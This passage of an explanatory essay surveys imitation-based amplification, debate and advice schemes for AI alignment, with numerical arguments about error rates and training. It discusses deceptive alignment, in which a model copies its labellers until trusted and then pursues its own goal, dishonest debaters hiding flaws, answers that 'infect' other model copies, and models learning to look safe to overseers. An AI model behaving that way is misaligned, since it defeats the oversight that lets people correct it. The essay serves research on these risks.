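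Dai suggested quantilization as one possible limit. It means choosing at random from the top answers instead of taking the very best. In the example above, a random choice from the top 1 per cent of answers would be misleading only 0.1 per cent of the time, however many candidates there were. But the very best honest answers would also be rare.

Developers can restrict approval and debate as well. Saunders suggested allowing debaters only direct quotations or sentences from a fixed library, or having a sceptical judge reject anything the judge doesn't understand. He still thought copying was more likely to be safe by default on problems that labellers can solve without search, and wanted to use it as much as possible. But he worried that many problems may need search. For example, he did not see how copying could discover better ways to split questions than people already use, unless something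 searched for them.

The safety advantage of copying comes from both the instructions to labellers and the loss function. If labellers submit the best of three answers at every node, developers have built an approval-seeking system even though they used an imitation loss.

### Errors deep in the tree

Christiano saw one advantage of debate over copying, which is that debaters can choose which subquestions to examine. If each question leads to ten others and the tree has six levels of subquestions, there are a million questions at the bottom. If M gets one of them wrong, training on a random 10,000 has a 1 per cent chance of including it. A debater who knew where the mistake was could lead the judge to it in six steps, and would want to, because exposing it would win the debate. In 2015, Christiano gave this as his main argument for debate.

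The advantage disappears if neither debater can find the mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument and hide its flaw so well that an honest opponent can only guess where it is.

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. According to Shah and colleagues, two early studies with human debaters found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. A later study found that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters. In another study, training language models to debate improved a judge's accuracy by about 4 per cent. Most of these tests hid a text from the judge and let the debaters read it. When the judge was a weaker language model with access to the same information, debate did not significantly improve on asking the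 judge directly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) concludes that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

Google DeepMind, where Shah and colleagues work, nevertheless planned to focus more on debate than on any other method of this kind. They found its theoretical properties compelling and could already test parts of it with language models.

### Why Christiano and Ought moved towards approval

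Christiano and Ought came to favour approval-based amplification over copying. The best-known summary of their reasons is second-hand. Dai wrote it in reply to Hubinger, mostly from emails that he, Hubinger, Christiano and Saunders had exchanged the previous September. He reported three reasons:

- Saunders, and presumably Christiano, thought that approval could also be outer aligned. Dai did not understand why, and Saunders said he still owed a full argument.
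- Christiano thought copying had a big problem once the amplified labeller could do more than the model was able to learn.
- Saunders found approval easier to test with people, because of the size of the trees and because experts who know the whole tree are available. He still leaned towards copying where possible.

Ought's film-review experiment shows what Saunders meant by the last of these. Participants only rated single steps. To test copying, they would have had to come up with the steps themselves.

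Dai proposed that an overly capable labeller could behave like a teacher, raising the difficulty until the model stopped learning and then lowering it or trying another approach. He got no reply on this point.

Christiano gave other reasons in his comments. He worried that a rough copy may lose whatever made the original useful, as in his example of the robot that drops the blocks. He also noted that a model that writes an answer piece by piece has to predict each piece from the ones before it, which can be harder than producing a whole answer in some other way.

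Training for approval has its own difficulty, which Christiano called informed oversight. A labeller has to understand an answer well enough to reward it correctly, even when the model knows more than they do. Christiano considered this the only reason to avoid reinforcement learning, but he saw no benefit in doing so because he believed researchers would have to solve informed oversight under any of these approaches.

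"Moved" may overstate the change in Christiano's case. In the comments on William_S's post, he said that he usually named reinforcement learning as the intended distillation method, except perhaps when comparing amplification to AlphaGo Zero. He normally used "imitation learning" to mean methods that infer a reward or try to fool a second model, not plain behaviour cloning.

Christiano and Hubinger therefore disagree partly about which difficulty matters more. Hubinger compared what the methods would produce if training were perfect, whereas Christiano worried about models that could not copy their labellers perfectly.

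### What copying costs in capability

A safe method does little good if developers abandon it for something stronger. Hubinger thought imitative amplification could remain competitive because it is a language-modelling problem and should benefit from general progress on language models. He accepted that copying text would probably not teach fine motor control, but he thought the first use of a very capable AI might be to help design its successor, and that language is rich enough for that work.

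Developers can also make copying favour the examples that matter most. The imitation loss is commonly criticised for treating every example alike, so that a question about a bridge's safety counts no more than one about its colour, but developers could give the safety question 100 times the weight. A perfect copy would still have the lowest loss, because the weights don't change which prediction is best for each question. A model too small to copy everything would make more of its mistakes on questions about colour. Developers could also have labellers answer more of the important questions.

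Work that people do by trial and error is a harder case for copying. Dai gave the example of designing a strong cryptosystem, which involves trying to break each candidate design. A labeller whose answers M copies seems to need to know how to find a successful attack, and may be limited to known methods, whereas one who trains by approval only has to recognise it. Christiano did not see why this would require an expert, since the labeller could always fall back on generating candidates and picking the best. That is the dangerous procedure in the table above. He agreed that trying things to see what works is sometimes the only option, and said that amplification would then have to make the candidates safe to evaluate.

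William_S expected each method to suit different conditions. A model could learn faster by copying when human answers are a good starting point, because it does not have to explore. Reinforcement learning could work better when human answers are a poor starting point, or when the model can't reproduce good ones exactly. If copying alone proved too weak, Hubinger was willing to combine methods, for example by training a model to approximate HCH and then using it to judge debates.

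### Can a copy of a person keep learning?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks copying has a much larger drawback, because a copy does not keep learning as a person does. He argued this in 2025 against a proposal by Cole Wyeth that resembles amplification. In Wyeth's scheme, a person takes advice from a slightly smarter AI under strict rules, and a model learns to copy the advised person. The copy then takes advice from a still smarter AI. Byrnes accepted that imitation can capture a snapshot of someone, but doubted that it could capture how they work things out over weeks and months. He called the first round of copying "a giant and unrecoverable step backwards in capabilities".

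Wyeth replied that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human should learn too. Byrnes challenged this idea with a thought experiment about chess. Suppose developers train AlphaZero only to grandmaster level, an Elo rating of 2,500, and record every stage of its improvement. They then train a language model on these records and freeze its weights. Byrnes asked whether the model could continue the improvement to 3,500, far beyond any human. Wyeth agreed that current systems could not, but he thought that future imitation learners could if they had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

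Developers could instead add a separate learning procedure to the copy. Byrnes pointed out that this would undermine the reason for copying. If an agent learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts, then keeps learning from the game score, it will soon stop being kind. Wyeth answered that he wanted better algorithms that would keep imitating a person for longer, including the way that person learns, and not a second objective.

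Byrnes set out the technical argument in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026). When a person or a game-playing program learns, its internal connections change over a long series of steps, each building on earlier ones. A language model with frozen weights has to reproduce the result without any such changes. Byrnes thinks it can imitate someone who has already spent a month on a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the process of learning a field missing from its training data.

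Commenters objected that a model can write notes to itself and read them later. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment about a model whose training data contains no linear algebra. Given a linear algebra textbook, it would have to work out every sentence from scratch each time it produced a word, and its own notes would be as obscure as the textbook. A commenter answered that each note could condense what the model had worked out so far, so that the next reading started further ahead. Reinforcement learning could also train a model to write notes that are useful to it. Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment.

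People who build these systems also disagree about how hard continual learning will be. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it is a major bottleneck. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that it is easier than it seems.

Byrnes's argument applies less to imitative amplification than to a single act of copying, because the labellers are people who learn between rounds, and each round changes M's weights. The problem remains in the lower levels of the tree, where M stands in for people as they were when they gave their answers. If a question requires someone to spend a month mastering a new subject, and nobody can divide that month into shorter questions, M would have to reproduce all that learning in one call.

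### How developers train leading models now

In practice, developers have moved from human demonstrations towards reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reported that Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind and Meta, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* traces the change through published training methods. It covers post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text:

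| Model | What it copied | What reinforcement learning did |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Human demonstrations | Raised predicted human ratings |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Its own best answers, chosen by a reward model | None during the model's own sampling |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | A starting set of examples, then filtered answers from its own training runs | Drove most of the improvement |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | More than ten specialist models | Trained the specialists |

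The developers in the Llama 3 entry sampled several answers, kept the ones that a model of human preferences rated highest, and trained on those. This is close to the procedure that Saunders described as imitation and Shah described as reinforcement learning.

Nathan Lambert, who runs Interconnects, said that developers no longer use much human demonstration data, as far as public information shows. They probably still use some human comparisons. The most detailed evidence comes from developers who publish their methods, and closed laboratories may work differently.

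*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the newest pattern. Developers first fine-tune separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, and improve each with reinforcement learning. A single student then writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token. With wᵢ as the weight given to specialist i, the loss is

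L = Σ wᵢ KL(student‖specialist i)

This is imitation that uses the reversed KL divergence and takes its situations from the student's own writing. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) lists it alongside DAgger, which collects situations the same way. This kind of distillation does not appear in the published recipes for some other 2026 models, including Kimi K2.5.

Copying therefore remains important, but models seldom copy people. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, even argue that post-training as a whole works mainly by fitting models to the kind of data developers will test them on. They took models with no pretraining, fine-tuned them on modern reasoning data, and found that they performed well above a trivial level on competitive mathematics and coding.

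Hubinger's safety argument doesn't carry over to the cycle of improving a system and then copying it, even though that cycle resembles amplification. A perfect copy of a specialist behaves just as the specialist does, so if reinforcement learning has taught the specialist to exploit its reward, the copy will too.

### What copying can add when the model is better than the labeller

What a model can gain from copying answers depends on where they come from. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that, in fine-tuning generally, demonstrations can teach a model something new if they contain it, but the loss does not help the model discover behaviour that they lack. On a task where M already beats its labellers, copying their unaided answers would make it worse.

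Amplification only requires that a labeller with M's help does better than M alone, but this gets harder as M improves. If M is right 95 per cent of the time, and the labeller corrects 40 per cent of its mistakes but spoils 5 per cent of its right answers, the pair is right 92.25 per cent of the time, so copying the pair's answers would lower M's accuracy. To break even, the labeller has to be 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, compared with 1.5 times if M is right only 60 per cent of the time.

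Some evidence suggests that people already struggle to meet this condition. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites OpenAI's research on CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise answers. The model outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the model alone. A developer could respond by letting labellers overrule M only where they have a good record of being right.

Copying is more useful when the right answer depends on what people want and no test can determine it. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that judges answers to hard-to-verify tasks against written criteria, with only a small set of human annotations. This is training for approval, mostly from a model, so the trained model may learn to please the judge. Training a model to copy a labeller's recorded decision about how to weigh cost against safety avoids this risk because no judge scores its answers.

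Even there, examples may not be enough. Anthropic researchers suggest that demonstrations can leave it unclear which principle a model should learn, especially when the principle is complex. They first train the model on documents that explain the intended principles, then on the demonstrations. In imitative amplification, labellers could similarly include their reasons in the answers that M copies.

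## Is a system built from imitated people safe?

Hubinger's safety argument for copying is that HCH consists only of people, whom an analyst can reason about. The argument could fail if a copy of one person is dangerous, if a group of harmless people does something harmful, or if training produces a model that only resembles a copy.

### A copy of one person

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a good copy of a person would not wipe out humanity. No human has ever gained total control over everyone else, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A model that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone. Since training pushes the model to be indistinguishable from its demonstrator, they think anyone who predicts such an outcome must show carefully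 how training would go wrong. Their claim is only about extinction, and a copy of a careless or dishonest person could still do a lot of harm.

One critic agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning. He argued that nobody has controlled humanity because nobody has been able to, so there is no evidence about what people would do if they could. He thought at least a tenth of people would probably take $10 trillion without others' consent if they could get away with it. In his view, imitators are safe mainly because they will be weak. Another commenter replied that people usually gain power slowly and become less eager for more as they get richer, so a faithful copy would stop well short of world domination.

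This dispute matters more for amplification than for ordinary copying, because amplification is meant to overcome human limits, and Cohen and Hutter sometimes rely on those limits. For example, they consider a model that continues a story about an AI taking over the world. They argue that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a copy of the author would write only a vague plan. An author who could consult a highly capable M might write a better one.

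Wei Dai has a related concern that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual situations. A person who spends a day answering one fragment of a question, without knowing what the answer is for, is in a fairly unusual situation.

### A planner without human limits

David Krueger, an AI researcher, worried that training a model to imitate a person might not produce a faithful imitation. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019), he pointed out that people make many decisions by planning. A flexible model that favours simple explanations should therefore learn something close to human planning, but probably not exactly the same. If a person plans only a limited time ahead, the model might learn to plan in the same way without the limit. It could then have a reason to seek power even though the person never had one.

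Krueger was very uncertain how much this mattered. He noted that small mistakes in copying might be harmless and that developers could choose kinds of model that are less likely to plan.

Cohen first thought the worry was about human-like planning for slightly wrong goals, which he did not think would cause a catastrophe. Krueger explained that he meant superhuman planning, which is probably simpler to describe. Cohen answered that the training data would rule this out, because a superhuman planner would do things the recorded people never did.

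This reply works only if the labellers' records contain enough decisions on which the human-like planner and the unlimited one would act differently. Suppose the unlimited planner starts out 1,000 times as plausible because it is simpler. Suppose also that, where the two differ, the human-like planner gives the person's actual choice a probability of 0.9 and the unlimited planner gives it 0.5. Each such decision shifts the odds toward the human-like planner by a factor of 1.8, so 12 of them are enough to cancel the initial advantage. Decisions on which the planners agree don't shift the odds. If labellers only answer short questions, their records may contain few decisions that reveal how far ahead they plan.

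Krueger called Cohen's reply a very good argument, but he was thinking of a neural network rather than an ideal Bayesian predictor. He suggested that networks often learn through sudden "aha" moments. A network might discover planning in general and only later learn the restrictions that make it human, with a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter later argued that if a better explanation is only a small change away, an advanced learning algorithm will probably find it.

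That is reassuring if people use only the finished model. But in imitative amplification, M answers the labeller's subquestions throughout training, so people would also rely on it during the period that worried Krueger.

The argument for safety also covers only pure imitation. Developers often train a model to predict text and then improve it by reinforcement learning, with a KL divergence penalty for moving too far from the original model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues show in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025) that this penalty is unreliable when the original model is a Bayesian predictor of trusted behaviour. Suppose the predictor gives a harmful action a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that always takes that action has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, for that step, and a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty.

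### Does a group inherit its members' good intentions?

Yudkowsky set out his objections to Christiano's approach in 2018. He accepted that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, but doubted that a large system could if its members each worked for a day and saw only a small part of the task.

Yudkowsky based his argument on the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Even if the whole system understands Chinese, the man can't use it to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know what any of the messages mean. In the same way, Yudkowsky argued, good people who operate the parts of a computer by hand do not make its program good, because their values can guide only what they understand.

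Yudkowsky asked how such a group could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. Each person starts the day knowing only arithmetic and is clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He did not see how they could invent the method except by carrying out the steps of some more intelligent program. They would then not know whether that program was using the method for good or ill.

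Christiano replied that he was not assuming a system of aligned parts must be aligned. In his view, systems become misaligned because something in them optimises for the wrong thing. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning people could carry out a harmful search without realising it, and that the plan would then fail. He thought the real disagreement was whether hard thinking can be divided into pieces that people understand, and he hoped experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

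His plan requires labellers to notice a harmful search when they see only a small part of it. A labeller asked for the most persuasive text out of a million could recognise the danger. But the group could run the same search as about a million separate choices between two texts, each of which might look harmless.

### How one corrupted answer spreads

The people in the tree read one another's answers, so a harmful answer at one node can influence the rest. It might contain a misleading philosophical argument, a threat, or text that exploits a weakness in the model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an analysis by the non-profit FAR.AI, warns that such an answer could "infect" the rest of the tree.

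Suppose a tree of subquestions has four levels below the original question. An answer from the bottom has to get past four people before it affects the final answer. If each of them misses an ordinary mistake half the time, the mistake gets through 6 per cent of the time. An answer so persuasive that it convinces 95 per cent of readers gets through 81 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the readers react independently, but copies of the same model share its weaknesses, so an answer that persuades one copy may persuade the others.

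FAR.AI rated the risk that different training methods would exploit the models that help with training. Its ratings are subjective:

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and similar methods | Medium | High | High |
| Ordinary imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
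| Imitative amplification | High | Low | Medium |

In imitative amplification, the model at the top of the tree has little incentive to elicit bad replies from its helpers, because it gains nothing from such replies and has reason to avoid questions that might produce them. But its ability to elicit them is high, because the helpers are copies of the model and it may be able to identify their weaknesses.

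A very capable model isn't necessarily hard to exploit. FAR.AI cites a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go-playing system, in 97 per cent of games, although training the program took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Go programs train specifically to withstand opponents, so this result is fairly discouraging for models that answer questions.

### Showing each person less

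Developers could make an attack harder by limiting how much each person in the tree can read. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are a billion possible three-word messages, and developers might be able to test M on all of them. There are 10⁶⁰ possible 20-word messages, far too many to test.

A low-bandwidth overseer is a labeller who sees only very short messages. This limit makes the labeller harder to manipulate but also less capable. Christiano acknowledged, for example, that a person who sees only small pieces of a text will translate it less well. The labellers would have to find new ways to divide up tasks that people normally do as a whole.

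The divisions also have to keep the system corrigible, meaning that it accepts human correction or even helps with it. Even a division that looks sensible can fail to do this. Suppose someone splits "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best by those values?" The system would then choose the best action according to a rough guess at the user's values. If the guess is wrong, it might pursue the wrong values very effectively instead of checking with the user.

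Short messages also raise Yudkowsky's objection again. Dai did not see how people could do complex tasks through such small messages without acting as parts of a program that none of them understands. Hubinger was sceptical that low-bandwidth labellers could do very much, and thought the labellers would need to see more.

Christiano took these problems seriously enough to pay for criticism. In *Prize for probable problems*, he awarded $5,000 for a post by Dai and the surrounding discussion, which included points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. He awarded another $3,000 for an argument about security amplification, his name for making a combined system harder to attack than its members.

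### Can voting make the tree reliable?

Accidental errors are a problem even if nobody attacks the system. The tree with three subquestions per node and four levels below the top has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes. If each node independently has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance that all 121 are right is 0.99¹²¹, or about 30 per cent. Some errors may not affect the final answer, but a safety argument that depends on every node being safe would fail in most trees.

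Christiano suggested in 2016 that several copies could check one another. Three agents would discuss a question, propose an answer each and vote on the proposals. In the simplest case, each question has one right answer, and the group goes wrong only if at least two of the three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

This raises the chance that all 121 nodes are right to about 96 per cent, at the cost of three times as many answers. But copies of one model often make the same mistakes. The table shows how much this matters:

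| Arrangement | Chance of error per node | Chance that all 121 are right |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1% | 30% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.03% | 96% |
| Majority of three, about half the errors shared | 0.5% | 54% |
| Majority of three, all errors shared | 1% | 30% |

Voting can make answers to hard questions less accurate. If each copy of the model independently gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three copies is wrong about 65 per cent of the time. Commenters on Christiano's proposal raised both the need for the copies to err independently and the problem of questions the model usually gets wrong.

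Christiano himself identified other difficulties. An open-ended question may have 99 good answers and one bad one. If the agents can't recognise one another's good answers, voting won't help them avoid the bad one. Agents that spend time criticising proposals have less time to think about the question. Voting works only if the agents have similar abilities, since a much cleverer dishonest agent could mislead the other two.

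Christiano therefore expected voting to make the system more reliable but less capable, and amplification to do the opposite. The method works only if the two together improve both reliability and capability. He thought this plausible but not certain, and warned that if they didn't, cascading errors could be fatal to the whole approach.

### Does training produce an imitator at all?

Even if a tree of real people would be safe, developers still need a model that is trying to copy them. This is the problem of inner alignment, or whether training produces a model that pursues its training objective. The imitation loss measures only the model's answers, so two models with different goals can have the same loss.

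The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which M has a goal of its own and understands that it is in training. It copies the labeller's answers because developers would otherwise change it. Once they start to rely on it, M no longer has this reason to copy and pursues its own goal. Developers could not rule this out from a low training loss, because M's copying would also produce one.

Cohen and Hutter think an imitator is unlikely to be deceptive. A process inside the network that helps predict people doesn't need to believe in a world that continues after the prediction. It receives information from the world but no evidence that its outputs affect the world. A deceptive model would also need a part that works out what the person would do, so that it could give the right answers. The scheming part would only have to approve those answers, and they write that "a rock could do that".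 Training should therefore reassign the scheming part's parameters to something more useful.

They acknowledge that this second argument is not conclusive and depends on how the network is built. The argument is more complicated if the two parts share most of their parameters. They also point out that the best-known examples of deceptive alignment involve reinforcement learning, but Hubinger, who helped develop the idea, maintains that it applies to any kind of machine learning.

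Amplification somewhat weakens the argument about the model's beliefs. M's reply to one subquestion affects what the labeller asks next and the answers that M later trains on. So M has some evidence that its outputs influence the world, which a model that only imitates old records would not have.

Yudkowsky argued that a model that can simulate a person planning how to reach a goal must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. An imitator might simulate someone planning to manufacture computers by sending emails, but no email goes out unless something connects the plan to an email account.

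In another discussion, Yudkowsky said that enough training on human thoughts would eventually produce a powerful optimiser that works out how to imitate them. A participant replied that the timing matters. He argued that current language models seem to optimise mainly because they imitate people who optimise. If that remains true until models are superhuman, he said, developers could use them before the danger arises.

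### Why rare failures are hard to see

Yudkowsky nevertheless thought exact imitation was a valuable idea. A developer can test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, but it is much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit a phone signal. An exact copy of a trusted person would avoid this problem, because its work would have the same properties as the person's.

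The safety of an inexact copy depends on how it differs from the person. Yudkowsky thought a copy of Christiano that was only slightly less intelligent would be fairly safe. A copy that merely passes as human could still have harmful features that people cannot detect.

Small differences can also be very hard to find. Suppose a dishonest model matches the labeller perfectly except that it gives one millionth of its probability to harmful messages. Its average loss is about 0.000001 higher than a perfect copy's. Telling the two apart with odds of 1,000 to 1 would take about 6.9 million answers from real people (ln 1,000 ÷ 0.000001). If each answer took a day, that would be nearly 19,000 years of work. Yet a tree that sends a quadrillion messages would contain about a billion harmful ones.

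Yudkowsky used numbers like these to argue against a plan to train many predictors and discard any that made bad predictions. Christiano guessed that a cleverer scheme might need only a few samples for each bad predictor, but he had become pessimistic about the plan for other reasons. He agreed that perfect imitation was not realistic. He hoped instead that a smarter overseer could look inside the model, and that other techniques could prevent its worst behaviour.

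Yudkowsky also argued that accurate imitation requires a very powerful model. Imitating a great Go player so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference is harder than beating that player. Developers might therefore need a dangerous system before they could build safe copies of people, although roughly imitating a person on one short task would require a less powerful model.

### Inspecting the model and training on the verdict

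Hubinger did not propose imitative amplification on its own. He described two versions, each with an extra safeguard against a misaligned M.

In the version with intermittent oversight, Amp(M) inspects M whenever developers update the target network, the separate copy that assists the labeller. The labeller and this copy search for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour using transparency tools, which partly reveal how a network works inside, and inputs designed to make M misbehave. If they find a problem, the developers can fix it or try another approach.

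The overseer is always at least as strong as the models that M learned to imitate. But M can become stronger than those models if it finds a more efficient way to produce their answers, and Hubinger considers finding one necessary for the method to be competitive. Even a weaker M might hide its deception if deception is easier to hide than to detect. The inspections therefore have to catch deception as soon as it appears, before M learns to conceal it.

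The other version, relaxed adversarial training, uses the overseer's verdict throughout training. With a weight λ for the importance of safety, the loss is roughly

L = imitation loss + λ × (probability of catastrophe, as judged by Amp(M))

This could steer M away from deception before it starts. But M might learn to look safe to the overseer without being safe, for instance by making its inner workings harder to understand. The extra term also gives M an incentive to win a favourable judgement, which is part of what copying was meant to avoid.

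Hubinger argued that the extra term should not change the result of perfect training, as long as the overseer would judge at least one perfect copy of HCH to be safe. In practice, if training tends to produce models that nobody can understand, the inspections would keep failing and developers could not use the method.

Deception is hard to detect directly, so Hubinger hoped to check for a simpler property, which he called myopia. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, without regard to the answer's consequences. It would have no reason to behave well now in order to gain influence later. It could still write out a far-sighted plan if the imitated person would have written one. The check would have to establish how M chooses its answers, because a deceptive model could give the same answers as a myopic one during training.

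### Imperfect copies of Bob

Hubinger and Yudkowsky later discussed these hopes in an exchange about an imaginary researcher called Bob, who is clever and wants the best for humanity. If developers could copy Bob into software and run the copy a million times faster, it could do a million years of thinking about how to make AI safe in one year. Another participant, Edouard, suggested that a model trained on Bob's behaviour might do the same job.

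Yudkowsky expected the world to end many years before anyone could make such a faithful copy of Bob, because dangerous AI is easier to build. "The imitated Bobs are imperfect," he wrote, and they would kill everyone if scaled up to do vast amounts of work. Bob's character was not his main objection. He thought sufficiently complicated arrangements could break even the real Bob, but he expected schemes based on HCH to fail long before that.

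Hubinger agreed that this was a legitimate answer to straightforward imitative amplification. If the only guarantee is that a model behaves like Bob, the model probably has a different goal that happens to produce similar behaviour. He said that amplifying such a model was clearly unsafe, and that even training it was probably unsafe. So he argues for HCH as a target without recommending the basic training loop.

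Hubinger still believed that some fairly simple kinds of agent would imitate safely. Even an agent that sincerely wants to imitate Bob might seize more computers to do it better. Hubinger proposed defining the agent's goal by the actions it outputs rather than by the state of the world, so that it would gain nothing by seizing computers. Yudkowsky asked whether Hubinger was imagining an old chess program with a known objective or a modern network with a loss function. Hubinger replied that he was first describing the kind of model developers should want, and that finding a way to train one was a separate step.

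### Advice instead of amplification

In 2025 Wyeth proposed Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation, which he developed with the AI researcher Abram Demski. As in imitative amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who has help, but the help comes from a slightly smarter AI adviser rather than from copies of the model. Wyeth relied on Cohen and Hutter's argument that the imitation step is probably safe, but he thought amplification through HCH was unstable and doomed. Byrnes objected that a copy cannot keep learning as a person does.

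The person follows a strict protocol meant to ensure that, on average, taking the advice cannot leave them worse off. The extra ability comes from training better advisers, whereas in HCH it comes from people dividing up the work.

Wyeth and Demski illustrate the protocol with a bet. The person can take $6 or have a computer pick one of ten coded numbers at random. Decoding the number reveals a digit, and the person wins $10 if the digit is 1. The person can't decode the numbers, but the adviser may be able to.

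- If the adviser proves that seven of the numbers win, the bet is worth at least $7, so the person should accept.
- If the adviser proves that only five win, the bet might be worth just $5. The adviser may have decoded the other five and kept quiet because they lose, so the person may do better to take the $6.
- If the other five are too hard even for the adviser to decode, it cannot have hidden their values on purpose. The person can give each an even chance of winning, which makes the bet worth $5 + $2.50 = $7.50.

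A person can trust advice more when they know what the adviser cannot work out. In the most cautious version, the adviser can only prove or fail to prove a statement the person has chosen. A program checks the proof and the person never reads it, so the adviser has almost no opportunity to manipulate them.

Wyeth said that most of the scheme's mathematics remained to be done, including the design of the protocol. The advisers might also cooperate against the person. Wyeth estimated a 25 per cent chance of catastrophic failure even if developers did everything right, though he thought the failure would probably come near human-level ability, when people might still recover.

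Wyeth later added a note saying he doubted the scheme was a workable plan by itself. A language model can do an enormous amount of calculation during its initial training and store the results, which makes it hard to say what it can't work out. In the bet, the person could then no longer be sure that the adviser hadn't already decoded the last five numbers. Wyeth still thought the scheme could help researchers make progress on the theory.
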